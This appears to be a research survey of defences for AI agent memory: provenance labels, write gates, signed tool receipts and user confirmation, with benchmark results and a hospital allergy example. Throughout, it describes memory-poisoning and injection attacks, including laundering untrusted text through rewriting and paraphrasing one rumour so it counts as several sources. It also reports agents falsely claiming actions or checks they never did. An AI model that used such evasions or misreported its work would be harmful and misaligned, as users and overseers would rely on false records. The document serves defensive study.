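- A gate that judges an item by its content, or by a derivation link that rewriting can remove, will sometimes allow an action that rests on untrusted material.
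- A system that does not record the origin when an item arrives will sometimes allow such an action too.
- TMA-NM's rules never allow one without the required support or approval.

To check the theorems, Louck described the system in TLA+, a formal language for specifying how a system can change from one state to the next. A program then checked a very small version with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two trusted parties. Each of the first two theorems needed only one example of a failure, such as storing untrusted text, rewording it and acting on it. For the third, the program examined all 3,270 reachable states and found no failure.

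To cover larger systems, the program also started from every state that satisfied a list of safety conditions, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that no single step broke the conditions. Louck then argues by hand that none of the steps depends on the number of slots or sessions. The case for memories of any size therefore rests partly on the machine check and partly on this written argument. It is persuasive because the rules are short and the steps are few.

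All three results assume that the monitor labels every channel correctly. They show that a label survives rewriting, but not that the labelled claim is true.

### Results on eight models

The benchmark covers 12 fields, including finance and healthcare, and actions such as paying someone, changing a setting or sending data. Louck ran it on eight models from six companies, among them GPT-5 chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared TMA-NM with simple versions of three other kinds of defence.

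| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Attacks with a disguised origin that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with trusted support | Legitimate actions allowed automatically, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether content looks trustworthy | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Following derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking labels within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
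| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts of each type: direct attacks, summaries, echoes and repetition. The true success rate of any one type of attack could still be as high as 2%. This result is unsurprising and mainly confirms that the program follows its rules, since the gate is a fixed rule and the benchmark gives it correct labels.

A test with the memory product mem0 is more informative, because mem0 rewrites what it stores. The monitor kept the labels in its own record, where the rewriting could not change them. Attacks succeeded in half of 96 trials without TMA-NM and in none with it, and the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions either way. Keeping the label outside the text therefore works with at least one real product. Each decision takes about a millionth of a second, while asking a language model to judge the content takes about two seconds.

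Promotion mattered for usefulness rather than safety. When Louck switched off promotion by trusted parties, attacks still failed, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

The last column of the table shows the burden that the protection places on users, who have to confirm any legitimate action that rests on untrusted information and lacks two trusted supporters. Louck did not measure how often two such supporters exist in ordinary work. Since specialist tests for penicillin allergy are rare, nearly every allergy-list decision that rests on untrusted information would go to a clinician.

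### When the origin is right and the claim is wrong

An authenticated channel shows who sent a message. If a transcription service drops the "no" from "no allergy to penicillin", its signature proves only that the wrong transcript came from that service. *PCM* (2026), a study of messages between agents, tested several existing protocols on false and replayed messages. One protocol that signs each message and checks for replays caught 30 of 50 replayed messages but none of the false ones, because the sender had signed them.

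*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes a related weakness of defences based on origin, including TMA-NM. In the paper's test, an agent chose between two software packages, and the publisher of one falsely claimed in its description that the other was no longer under development. The publisher wrote this under its own name, so the recorded origin was correct. The agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 pairs, and did so again when each description was explicitly presented as its publisher's own statement.

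Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a speaker has standing, meaning that it is entitled to make claims about the subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to declare a competitor's package dead. Standing is easier to check than truth because the catalogue already records who owns what. Their check stopped 130 of 131 successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. A hospital could use the same check. An allergy clinic would have standing to report its own test, while a pharmacy would have standing to report what it dispensed but not what the clinic found. TMA-NM, by contrast, would mark both systems' statements "act" if both were on the approved list.

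TMA-NM also leaves the agent's answers largely unprotected, because it controls actions but lets everything into memory. A doctor might ask the agent about allergies, get a wrong answer based on an untrusted note, and then change the prescription themselves. Louck reports that untrusted memories still biased answers under every defence in the benchmark, including TMA-NM.

This bias can be large. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added plain false statements to an agent's memory until they made up 1.2% of it. The share of questions the agent answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. A screening program that looked for malicious content accepted all 360 false statements. Ranking trusted memories higher helped, but only with a setting so strong that it practically excluded untrusted ones. With that setting, accuracy was 4% when the evidence needed for the answer had come through an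 untrusted channel. A patient's recollection is often the only evidence of an allergy, so a hospital could not safely hide all notes based on patients' recollections.

Storing other people's claims as claims may be a better solution. The memory store in *Ground Truth First* (2026) does this without special permission rules, and its agent presented none of 14 planted claims as fact in 42 trials. The tests did not include attackers who adapt to the system, and the study found one leak of the kind that Louck describes.

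TMA-NM does not cover memory shared between agents. This is a major limitation for records of truth, because a claim's label does not follow it into the chart unless the chart stores the label. Louck suggests that several monitors could recognise one another's labels but has not built such a system. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that harmful information is harder to remove once an agent has passed its memories to others.

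### How far a label should spread

A language model's output does not show which inputs it used for a note, so the inheritance rule is safest if it assumes the model used everything it had read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system built on this assumption. Once an untrusted email enters the conversation, FIDES treats everything the model produces afterwards as untrusted, and under a strict policy the agent can no longer take consequential actions.

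FIDES limits the spread by hiding data from the model. It puts the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the agent can forward the email without reading it. If the agent needs to know something about the contents, a second model without access to tools reads them and answers in a restricted format, such as yes or no. The policy can allow such an answer to guide an action, because a yes or no leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

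On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack. It completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The approach works well against attacks that need to insert instructions. It offers much less protection against a false allergy, because a wrong answer to the yes-or-no question "Does this patient have a penicillin allergy?" is enough to cause the error.

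Labelling each item separately is less restrictive than labelling a whole session. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares the two approaches and calls session labels sound but "unusable", since one web excerpt can block most of the session's memory. AuthMem-Bench found a similar result when it tested using the lowest label in each conversation. *AgentKernel* labels single items instead, even though this will sometimes miss a source.

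*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao et al., 2026) describes the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), which also labels items separately. Each claim gets the lowest label among the sources that support it. From lowest to highest, the labels are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. External information is enough for an agent to look things up, but a purchase or a change to a record needs a user-confirmed source. Writing "user-confirmed" in the memory itself has no effect, because the gate checks only fields that the platform maintains. Under this policy, even the clinic's report would need a clinician's confirmation before it changed the chart.

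In one set of 30 attacks, memories written by a Qwen model led to the forbidden action in 93% of cases without a defence and in none with PPMF, which still allowed all 12 confirmed actions. Xu and colleagues also tested faulty labels. With 20% of the provenance missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81% of legitimate actions were completed. With 10% of the confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. A write gate should therefore treat an unlabelled claim as untrusted, even though this blocks some legitimate actions, because guessing its source could create a false label that lets errors through.

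*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) takes a finer approach, estimating on a scale from 0 to 1 how much each source influenced a new memory. The memory gets the least trusted label among the sources above a threshold. If no source reaches the threshold, the system treats the memory as trusted. This default is risky when a note is rewritten several times. In one of the paper's examples, the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step. By the fifth step it is about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the untrusted label disappears.

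Influence is also a poor measure of importance, because a source that contributed only the word "no" may have determined the meaning of the whole note. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that refuses sensitive actions based on memories without a recorded source, but it also blocks some actions based on memories the user stored directly. Their most useful addition is a repair step. If the agent takes a payment's recipient from an untrusted note and a trusted bill names the right one, the gate substitutes the name on the bill. Of 13 legitimate tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, nine succeeded when the gate checked and repaired single values, and none did when it blocked every mixed context.

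*ClawMMU* has the strictest inheritance rule. It counts the model as an input with the lowest authority, so everything the model writes has the lowest label until the owner approves it. Tool results start with the lowest label too, so even "penicillin" copied from the clinic's report would need the owner's approval before the agent could enter it in the chart. The monitor treats values it cannot trace, such as ones the model invented, the same way. This closes the gap in step 1 of TMA-NM.

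*ClawMMU* can also withdraw memories, which TMA-NM cannot. Each source has a counter that goes up when the owner revokes or corrects it, and each derived memory records its sources' counters. If a clinic disproves an allergy and the hospital revokes the old entry, every summary based on that entry fails the check the next time the agent retrieves it. Nobody has implemented the design yet, so there is no evidence on how often it would interrupt its users.

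Company practice has begun to move in the same direction. In June 2026 Microsoft published five principles for AI memory:

- establish the user's intent and the information's provenance before storing it;
- enforce boundaries outside the model;
- reassess a memory whenever the agent retrieves it;
- give security teams a full record of changes and access;
- let users review, edit and delete what the system remembers.

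Microsoft describes more conventional protections for its 365 Copilot assistant. Classifiers remove suspected malicious instructions before the assistant stores a memory, another check compares the write with the user's request, and an audit log records the change. The company says it aims to trace memories from their source to their later influence, but it mentions no rule limiting what a memory may do based on its source.

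## Epistemic Guard, a write gate that demands signed evidence

Maxwell (2026) describes Epistemic Guard, an open-source program that sorts what an agent wants to store into seven source classes and always refuses two of them. TMA-NM lets every claim into memory and restricts its use later, whereas Epistemic Guard decides at the point of storage. Epistemic Guard is therefore closer to a permission table by source class.

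### Seven source classes

Maxwell does not discuss medical records, so the allergy examples in the table are interpretations.

| Source class | May be stored | Allergy example |
|---|---|---|
| USER_EXPLICIT | Yes | A clinician types that the patient is allergic |
| USER_CONFIRMED | Yes | A clinician approves the agent's proposed entry |
| TOOL_VERIFIED | Yes | The allergy clinic's system returns a positive test |
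| LISP_ASSERTION (a statement in the programming language Lisp) | Yes | A coded rule that amoxicillin is a penicillin |
| INFERRED | Yes | The agent draws a conclusion that enough independent sources support |
| LLM_NARRATION (the model's own prose) | No | The agent writes that the patient is allergic and cites nothing |
| TOOL_CONTENT_UNTRUSTED | No | A transcript contains the patient's remark |

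The gate accepts only claims with a valid digital signature, a code calculated from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message. Epistemic Guard has a separate key for each of the five writable classes and no function for signing claims in the other two. As with PPMF, an agent gains nothing by writing "the user confirmed this" in its prose.

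The weak point is the code that requests the signature. If a developer's program passes the model's guess to the function that signs inferences, the guess will get a valid signature. The model writes both narration and inference as text, so the gate needs some outside test to tell them apart. For claims from the web, the gate counts sources. An allergy inferred from old prescriptions has no web pages to count, so a hospital would need its own test.

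The gate can also only accept or refuse an entry. It can't record the patient's remark provisionally, so the remark would stay out of the store until a clinician confirmed it. Once an entry is accepted, the database blocks any attempt to change or delete it. A hospital would have to correct a false allergy record by adding a later entry, and every program that reads the store would have to check for that correction.

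### Signed tool receipts

Epistemic Guard gets its evidence about tools from a proxy, a separate program that relays all messages between the agent and its tools. The tools must use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting them to agents. After each call the proxy signs a receipt with the following information:

- the call's number, the tool's name and the values the agent sent;
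- a hash of the output, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the output;
- whether the tool ran, whether it succeeded, and any error code;
- the time and, optionally, the session.

The proxy holds the signing key and removes it from the settings it passes to the tools, so neither the model nor a tool can forge a receipt. This protection fails if the key is in a file that other programs on the same computer can read. Maxwell therefore recommends running the proxy under its own user account or in a container.

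The receipts distinguish four outcomes.

| What happened | Recorded as run | Recorded as successful |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finished normally | Yes | Yes |
| The tool reported an error | Yes | No |
| The server rejected the request as invalid | No | No |
| The server crashed during the call | Yes | No |

Recording a crash as a run is the cautious choice, because the tool may have changed something before it failed. A call the agent only claims to have made leaves no receipt. If the clinic's report fails to open, the receipt records the failure and cannot support a "verified" label.

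*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposed similar receipts in March. In Basu's system, NabaOS, the model gives each claim in its answer a label, such as tool output, inference, outside testimony or absence ("no emails found"), and names the receipt that supports it. A program then compares the claim with facts from the tool's output, such as the number of results. In a test with 1,200 answers containing planted errors and 600 clean ones, the program detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean answers. Detection fell to 82.3% for inferences presented as facts, where the program relies partly on the model's own labels. Natural errors may be harder to detect than planted ones.

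NabaOS uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. Epistemic Guard avoids this by using public keys, which would let another hospital check the evidence without being able to forge it. But the hospital that runs the agent would also control the proxy and its signing key, so the receipts protect against forgery by the model but not by the hospital. *Notarized Agents* (2026) finds the same arrangement in several other receipt schemes and proposes that the system receiving the agent's request sign instead. In the allergy example, the clinic's system would sign the receipt for its own report.

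Wherever the key is kept, a receipt proves only that a tool gave a certain answer. Maxwell acknowledges that a faulty or malicious tool can get a valid receipt for a false answer. In Basu's test, 1.3% of the claims marked "fully verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool's output was wrong. The share could be much higher in a hospital, where untested penicillin allergy labels from the chart would count as TOOL_VERIFIED.

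A receipt also does not show that the agent understood the answer. A program can use the hash to confirm that a saved copy of the clinic's report is unchanged, but the receipt is still valid if the report is negative and the agent writes "allergic". Data Flow Control could catch this error if the result is in a database column.

### Counting copied pages once

Before an agent may store a claim from the web as an inference, Epistemic Guard counts the independent sources for it. Three websites may carry the same news agency's story, so counting web addresses would give three sources instead of one. Epistemic Guard therefore merges near-identical pages before counting, which is a rough way to allow for shared origins when nobody has recorded where the text came from.

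To compare two pages, the program splits each into overlapping runs of words and divides the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. The score ranges from 0 for no shared runs to 1 for identical texts. The pages count as one source if the score is at least 0.55 for four-word runs or 0.25 for three-word runs, and two other similarity measures can also trigger a merge. One small model removes boilerplate before the comparison, and another checks for contradictions between sources.

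The support a claim needs depends on its risk. A classifier rates the claim as low, medium or high hazard, with medicine, finance and security among the high-hazard subjects. A 12-cell table combines these ratings with four standards of proof. The required support also depends on whether the agent wants to mention the claim casually, store it as an inference, state it without a hedge or take an irreversible action based on it. Copies of one story count as one source, so a high-hazard claim that rests only on them fails.

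Maxwell tested the merging on groups of copied pages, with 50 groups for each degree of rewriting.

| Change to the copies | Groups merged into one source |
|---|---|
| New dateline or footer only | 100% |
| About 15% of the wording | 100% |
| About 30% of the wording | 40% |
| About 45%, with clauses rearranged | 0% |
| More than 80% | 0% |

A rough calculation explains the sudden drop. If someone replaces 15% of the words at random, a run of three words stays intact with probability 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. The similarity is then about 0.61 / (2 − 0.61) ≈ 0.44, well above the threshold of 0.25. With 30% replaced, the similarity is about 0.21, so only some pairs reach the threshold by chance. With 45% replaced, it is about 0.09.

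Anyone can therefore make one rumour pass as three sources by asking a language model to paraphrase it. In medical records, the method would recognise a paragraph that clinicians had pasted into five notes, but it could count a scribe's summary and a doctor's account of the same remark as two sources. It might also mistake separate tests from two clinics for copies because both clinics used the same standard form. Maxwell does not report how often the program merges independent pages.

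### What the other tests measured

Maxwell sent 300 writes to the memory store. The gate accepted all 200 that had valid signatures and blocked all 100 unauthorised ones, half of them labelled as narration and half signed with forged keys. This confirms that the code follows its rule, but because the test narration was correctly labelled, it doesn't show how often a guess would be given the wrong class. The proxy also recorded the right outcome for all 40 test calls, ten for each of the four outcomes.

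Checking what the agent tells its user is harder. A small model looks for claims that the agent has changed something outside the conversation, such as "I've sent the email". A program then searches for a receipt of a successful call with a matching action and target. If it finds none, it rejects the reply and can prompt the agent to try again.

| Test | Unsupported replies caught | Acceptable replies wrongly flagged |
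|---|---|---|
| 250 replies collected in advance | 118 of 122 | 13 of 128 |
| 60 live replies from two open models | 25 of 26 | 13 of 34 |

The live test is closer to real use because the replies followed actual tool calls through the proxy. The check caught nearly every unsupported reply but also flagged 38% of the acceptable ones. Without the receipts, its accuracy fell from 77% to 58%. A general language model with 12 billion parameters was right 80% of the time when given a list of the calls that had run, but with only 60 replies, its lead over the check could easily be chance. Maxwell did not test the leading commercial models as judges.

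Unsupported replies made up 43% of the live test. If they made up 10% in ordinary use and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in five would be correct. Maxwell accepts the false alarms because each requires one more attempt by the model, while a missed false claim can corrupt stored data. This is reasonable when the model does the extra work, but less so if each flag goes to a clinician.

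In seven of the 13 false alarms, the agent said it had tried something and failed. Rejecting these replies is unfortunate because the logs in *AgentSWE* contradicted none of the agents' admissions of failure, and a model that has to rewrite an honest admission might make it less accurate. The other six false alarms involved tools whose names the program did not recognise, which a developer could fix by adding the names.

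The check may also miss an agent's false claim that it read something, because the check looks for claimed changes and opening a clinic's report changes nothing. Such false claims were common in studies of agents that reported checks they had never run. A write gate could cover this case by requiring a receipt for the report itself, but only if every tool runs through the proxy. An agent that can also run commands directly on the computer can act without leaving a receipt, and the current version needs extra software to handle tools on remote servers.

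### Internet-Drafts on memory provenance

Source labels and receipts are more useful if other organisations' software can read them. In *Substrate Provenance Grammar*, Morrison (2026) points out that a program receiving a model's output has no standard way to tell where an assertion came from, such as whether the model drew it from its training. Morrison's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it.

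Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, describes a companion draft that comes close to basing permission on source. The companion draft would tag every memory write with a source class and quarantine content that does not come from the user's intent. Taken literally, this rule would quarantine an allergy clinic's report along with a stranger's email. Under the main draft, the record of an agent's action can include a statement that the decision used no quarantined memories. Rampalli warns that this statement is only a claim by the system that produced the record until someone checks it against the memory store.

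*The ApertoMemory Format* (Ferro, 2026) bases trust on the key that signed a memory and ignores any trust level written inside it. A serious flaw in the first version let a signer use its own key while claiming to be someone else and still pass the signature check. In the new version, the claimed author must match the key. If a user stops accepting a key, every memory signed with it loses its trusted status the next time a program reads it. A program that re-signs another author's memory must also mark it, because the new signature shows who handled the memory and not who wrote it, a distinction often lost in copied hospital notes.

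*Architecture and Data Model for Persistent Memory in Agentic Systems* (Infantado and Leroux, 2026) describes a design that allows provisional entries, which Epistemic Guard lacks. A proposed memory can have the status "candidate", which keeps it out of ordinary searches until a review promotes it. A separate field marks the claim as unverified, corroborated, disputed or rejected, so an entry can be in active use and still unverified. Infantado and Leroux state that a corroborated claim can still be false.

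*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format for receipts that the agent signs and the party that delegated the task can also sign. Even two signatures do not prove that the tool worked correctly or that the signers did not collude. The draft also warns that a hash does not hide a value that is easy to guess. If a clinic's system returned only "positive" or "negative", anyone with the receipt could hash both words and see which one matched. Epistemic Guard can already exchange receipts in the format of another Internet-Draft, AER-1, and handled all 58 of that draft's official test cases correctly.

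Morrison's draft was due to expire on 29 November 2026. The other four drafts on memory and receipts, all from July, expire in January 2027 unless their authors renew them. Ferro's is intended as "experimental" and the other three as "informational", so none of the four would become an internet standard even if the IETF published it as planned.

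## What a write gate costs, measured on six models

A gate that stops weakly sourced claims also stops some true ones, such as when a supplier really has changed banks and an email is the only notice. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measures how often source-based rules interrupt honest work, and how much of the protection comes from the rules rather than from the model's own caution. As in TMA-NM, the agent can store almost anything, and software outside the model limits what the agent may do with each entry.

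### Sixty sessions of office work

Motwani simulated an office assistant that deals with twenty invented companies, paying invoices, sending usage reports and preparing drafts. One run has 60 sessions and 135 requests. Early in the run the user states 20 details directly, such as the account a company wants to be paid into. Another 15 genuine details appear only in outside documents. Motwani also planted 30 false entries in such documents, each relevant to a request that comes 1 to 40 sessions later. Some contradict the user, some supply a detail the user never gave, and some call for an extra action.

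After reading a document, the model proposes what to remember. When a request arrives, it receives the stored entries on that topic and either picks one to use or asks the user. Software stores, labels and retrieves the entries. Every five sessions, it also merges entries on the same topic and keeps the newest value.

Each model worked under three conditions:

- **No labels.** Entries have no recorded source.
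- **Labels shown.** Each entry is marked as trusted if the user stated it, and as untrusted if the model wrote it after reading an outside document in that session. The model sees the labels, but nothing enforces them.
- **Labels enforced.** The agent cannot act on an untrusted value until the user confirms it. A value from the user outranks any other, and the software never merges trusted entries with untrusted ones.

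In both conditions with labels, untrusted entries expire after 20 sessions. A simulated user confirms every correct value and, by default, one in ten false values.

### Labels shown and labels enforced

The table shows how often a planted entry led to a wrong action, out of 150 for each model. The last column covers requests where the model saw labels and had only untrusted entries to act on.

| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Acted on an untrusted entry when it had no other |
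|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 347 of 349 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 145 of 214 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 19 of 196 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 197 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0 of 94 |

Without labels, most of the variation comes from what the models saved. Llama saved every planted entry and Haiku only 6%. The more cautious models also left out true information. Eight of the genuine documents gave a company's payout account, and Haiku saved three of these accounts and Luna none.

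The last column shows why labels alone were enough for four models. All six could read the labels. In all 990 cases where a model had both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it chose the trusted one. The models differed when only an untrusted entry was available. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on it, Luna rarely did, Terra did about two-thirds of the time, and Llama almost always did.

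Motwani suggests that the difference could arise because some companies train their models to give less weight to text that arrives through tools, but did not test this. A hospital can't tell in advance how a model will treat labels, and an update could change it. This uncertainty is the main argument for enforcement, even though enforcement made almost no difference to attacks on the four cautious models. The planted texts were also simple and did not adapt to the defence. A cleverer attacker might get past a model that is only given labels, but the enforced rules don't depend on wording and can fail only at the user's confirmation.

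### Fifteen exchanges in 105 requests

Motwani then removed the planted entries and ran everything again to measure the cost when nobody is attacking.

| Model | Completed without the user: no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Remaining requests under enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% | 10% confirmed, 4% detail missing |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% | 6% confirmed, 2% model asked, 6% detail missing |
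| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% | 1% confirmed, 6% model asked, 7% detail missing |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% | 12% model asked, 2% detail missing |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% | 13% model asked, 1% detail missing |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% | 9% model asked, 5% detail missing |

All six models reached 86% under enforcement because of how Motwani built the workload. Each run had 105 requests with a known right answer, and 15 facts came only from outside documents. Each of these facts required one exchange with the user, the first time a request to act depended on it. So 15 of the 105 requests (14.3%) required an exchange, and the other 90 (85.7%) did not. After the exchange, the software stored the value as the user's own statement, so it did not expire or need another exchange. Across all models and runs, the simulated user had to supply a detail 354 times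 and never supplied the same one twice.

In general, if each of *F* outside facts requires one exchange with the user over *R* requests, the agent completes a share of 1 − *F*/*R* of the requests without help. With the same 15 facts and 1,000 requests, only 1.5% would involve the user, and an office that pays the same suppliers every month is close to this case. If every request relied on a new outside fact, every request would involve the user. A hospital admitting new patients is closer to this case, because each patient brings facts that the agent has never confirmed.

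The figure also comes from runs in which the simulated user always knew the right answer and gave it at once, and no genuine fact changed. A supplier that changed banks twice would require three exchanges instead of one. A real user might also look up the answer in the email that the agent had treated as untrusted, which would add an exchange but no evidence. However, the software treated everything the model wrote after reading an outside document in that session as untrusted, and tracing each fact to its own source could reduce the number of exchanges.

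Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku responded to the label by asking the user for the detail. Llama proposed the untrusted value, and the software asked the user to confirm it. Motwani considers a confirmation arguably less work for the user, because it shows the value and its source. But it is also easier to get wrong, since a user can approve a value without checking it, while an open question requires an answer.

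The model had never saved some of the missing details, and others had expired. Without labels, Sonnet, Gemini and Llama never lacked a detail, but under enforcement they lacked a detail in 1–4% of requests. Expiry limits how long a planted entry can last, but it deletes genuine facts just as readily. On an allergy list, it could silently remove a warning that a patient needed. It would be safer to ask about an old, unconfirmed allergy at the next visit.

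### Why models asked the same question twice

Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed fewer requests when they only saw labels than when software enforced them, because trusted memory entries were merged with untrusted ones. Suppose a supplier's email gives a billing address, and the user gives the same address when the agent asks. The memory then has an untrusted entry from the email and a trusted one from the user. At the next consolidation, the software merges them, and the inheritance rule gives the merged entry the lower trust label and the earlier expiry date. The next time the agent needs the address, it sees an untrusted entry and asks the user again.

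Repeated questions account for all of the extra questions. In the five runs with labels shown, Sonnet had 130 exchanges with the user, 55 of them about a detail the user had already supplied. Gemini had 155 exchanges, including 80 repeats, and Haiku had 129, including 54 repeats. Without the repeats, each model had 75 exchanges, which matches 15 facts in each of the five runs.

When planted entries were present, merging could also damage details the user had stated from the start, and Sonnet lacked the detail it needed in 12% of requests with labels shown, compared with 2% under enforcement.

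The inheritance rule suits a claim that needs all its inputs. Here each entry supported the address on its own, and for such cases the trust calculation of Green and colleagues takes the higher label. Taking the higher label would still be unsafe if the two entries disagreed, because the merged entry could combine the email's newer value with the user's label. The enforced version avoids both errors by keeping the entries separate.

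### Full utility in one study, ignored tags in another

Louck reported that TMA-NM allowed 100% of legitimate actions, but that figure covers only actions with support from trusted parties. Motwani's 15 outside facts lacked such support, so the figure is compatible with the 14% loss. Louck also varied the number of independent supporters. When the rule required two, it allowed every action that had two and blocked every action that had one. The rule would therefore allow all legitimate actions only in an office where everything has a second trusted source.

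The loss from TMA-NM could exceed 14% in Motwani's office, because each approval covers a single action and leaves the stored label unchanged. Paying the same supplier every month would require an approval every month. Motwani's software requires only one approval, but if someone gives it carelessly, a false value gains lasting trust.

Kwon concluded that agents ignore a passive "unverified" tag, while four of Motwani's models obeyed labels almost perfectly. Kwon's own results were more mixed in a second task, where an agent approved expenses using a memory that overstated the budget. The tag reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of wrong decisions from 67% to 6%, but GPT-4o mini's stayed at 66%. The effect of labels therefore depends on the model in both studies, and Kwon's models are older. Llama 4 Maverick mostly disregarded labels in Motwani's study, as the weaker models did in Kwon's tests.

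The design of the label probably matters too. Zhan and colleagues tested a general warning that memory might be distorted or unreliable. It roughly halved unauthorised actions, to 26.2%, but cut authorised ones just as much, to 26.1%. Labels that distinguished one entry from another stopped most unauthorised actions without this drop in authorised ones. Kwon's tag was closer to a general warning, whereas Motwani's labels separated the user's statements from everything else and named the document behind each untrusted entry. Neither Kwon nor Motwani tried the other's labels, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the labels and how much from the models.

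### The person who confirms

Under enforcement, the only planted entries that succeeded were ones the simulated user approved. Motwani varied how often that happened.

| Share of false values the user approves | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-6 Luna | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 10.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 15.3% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 0% |

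A careless user did no harm with Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku because these models never proposed a false value for approval. With Llama, at the two higher approval rates, the share of planted entries that succeeded was about a third of the approval rate, probably because only a third of the planted entries supplied a missing detail. The software blocked the extra actions and ranked the user's own values above the contradictory ones, so neither kind of entry should have reached the user for approval.

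Real people may approve far more than half. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of a coding agent. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary permission prompt. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automatic check. The testers also had less reason to be careful, because they were not working on their own projects. If Motwani's user approved false values as often as these testers approved the command, about 29% of the planted entries would succeed with Llama instead of 5%. This extrapolation is rough, because people may look more closely at a change of bank account than at a line of code.

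Other evidence suggests that people approve frequent prompts out of habit. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports, and prompts that did not show a command's effect in 31. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of agents also erodes the skills a supervisor needs to notice mistakes.

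Promotion by confirmation is less reliable when people approve claims without checking them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A claim that someone approved as the fiftieth prompt of the day gets the same "confirmed" label as one that a clinician investigated.

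People seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Under enforcement, Llama triggered about ten confirmations per 100 requests, far fewer than the dozens or hundreds of daily prompts that Anthropic describes for developers. Users are therefore more likely to consider a prompt carefully if the gate prompts them only about doubtful sources than if it prompts them about every action.

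The content of the prompt also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions, often because of something several steps earlier.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
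|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the history and its consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Combining it in one statement reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The statement did not help when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. One such chain is an allergy inferred from prescriptions that followed a disproved allergy label, so a clinician might miss it even with a good prompt.

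### Asking for fewer approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts the approvals an agent needs to complete its tasks. Its agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but also takes the security rules into account when it plans. For example, it avoids reading untrusted documents that the task does not require.

Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across its completed AgentDojo tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, and FIDES completed 75.7%. With o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed up to 2.9 times as many approvals as Prudentia.

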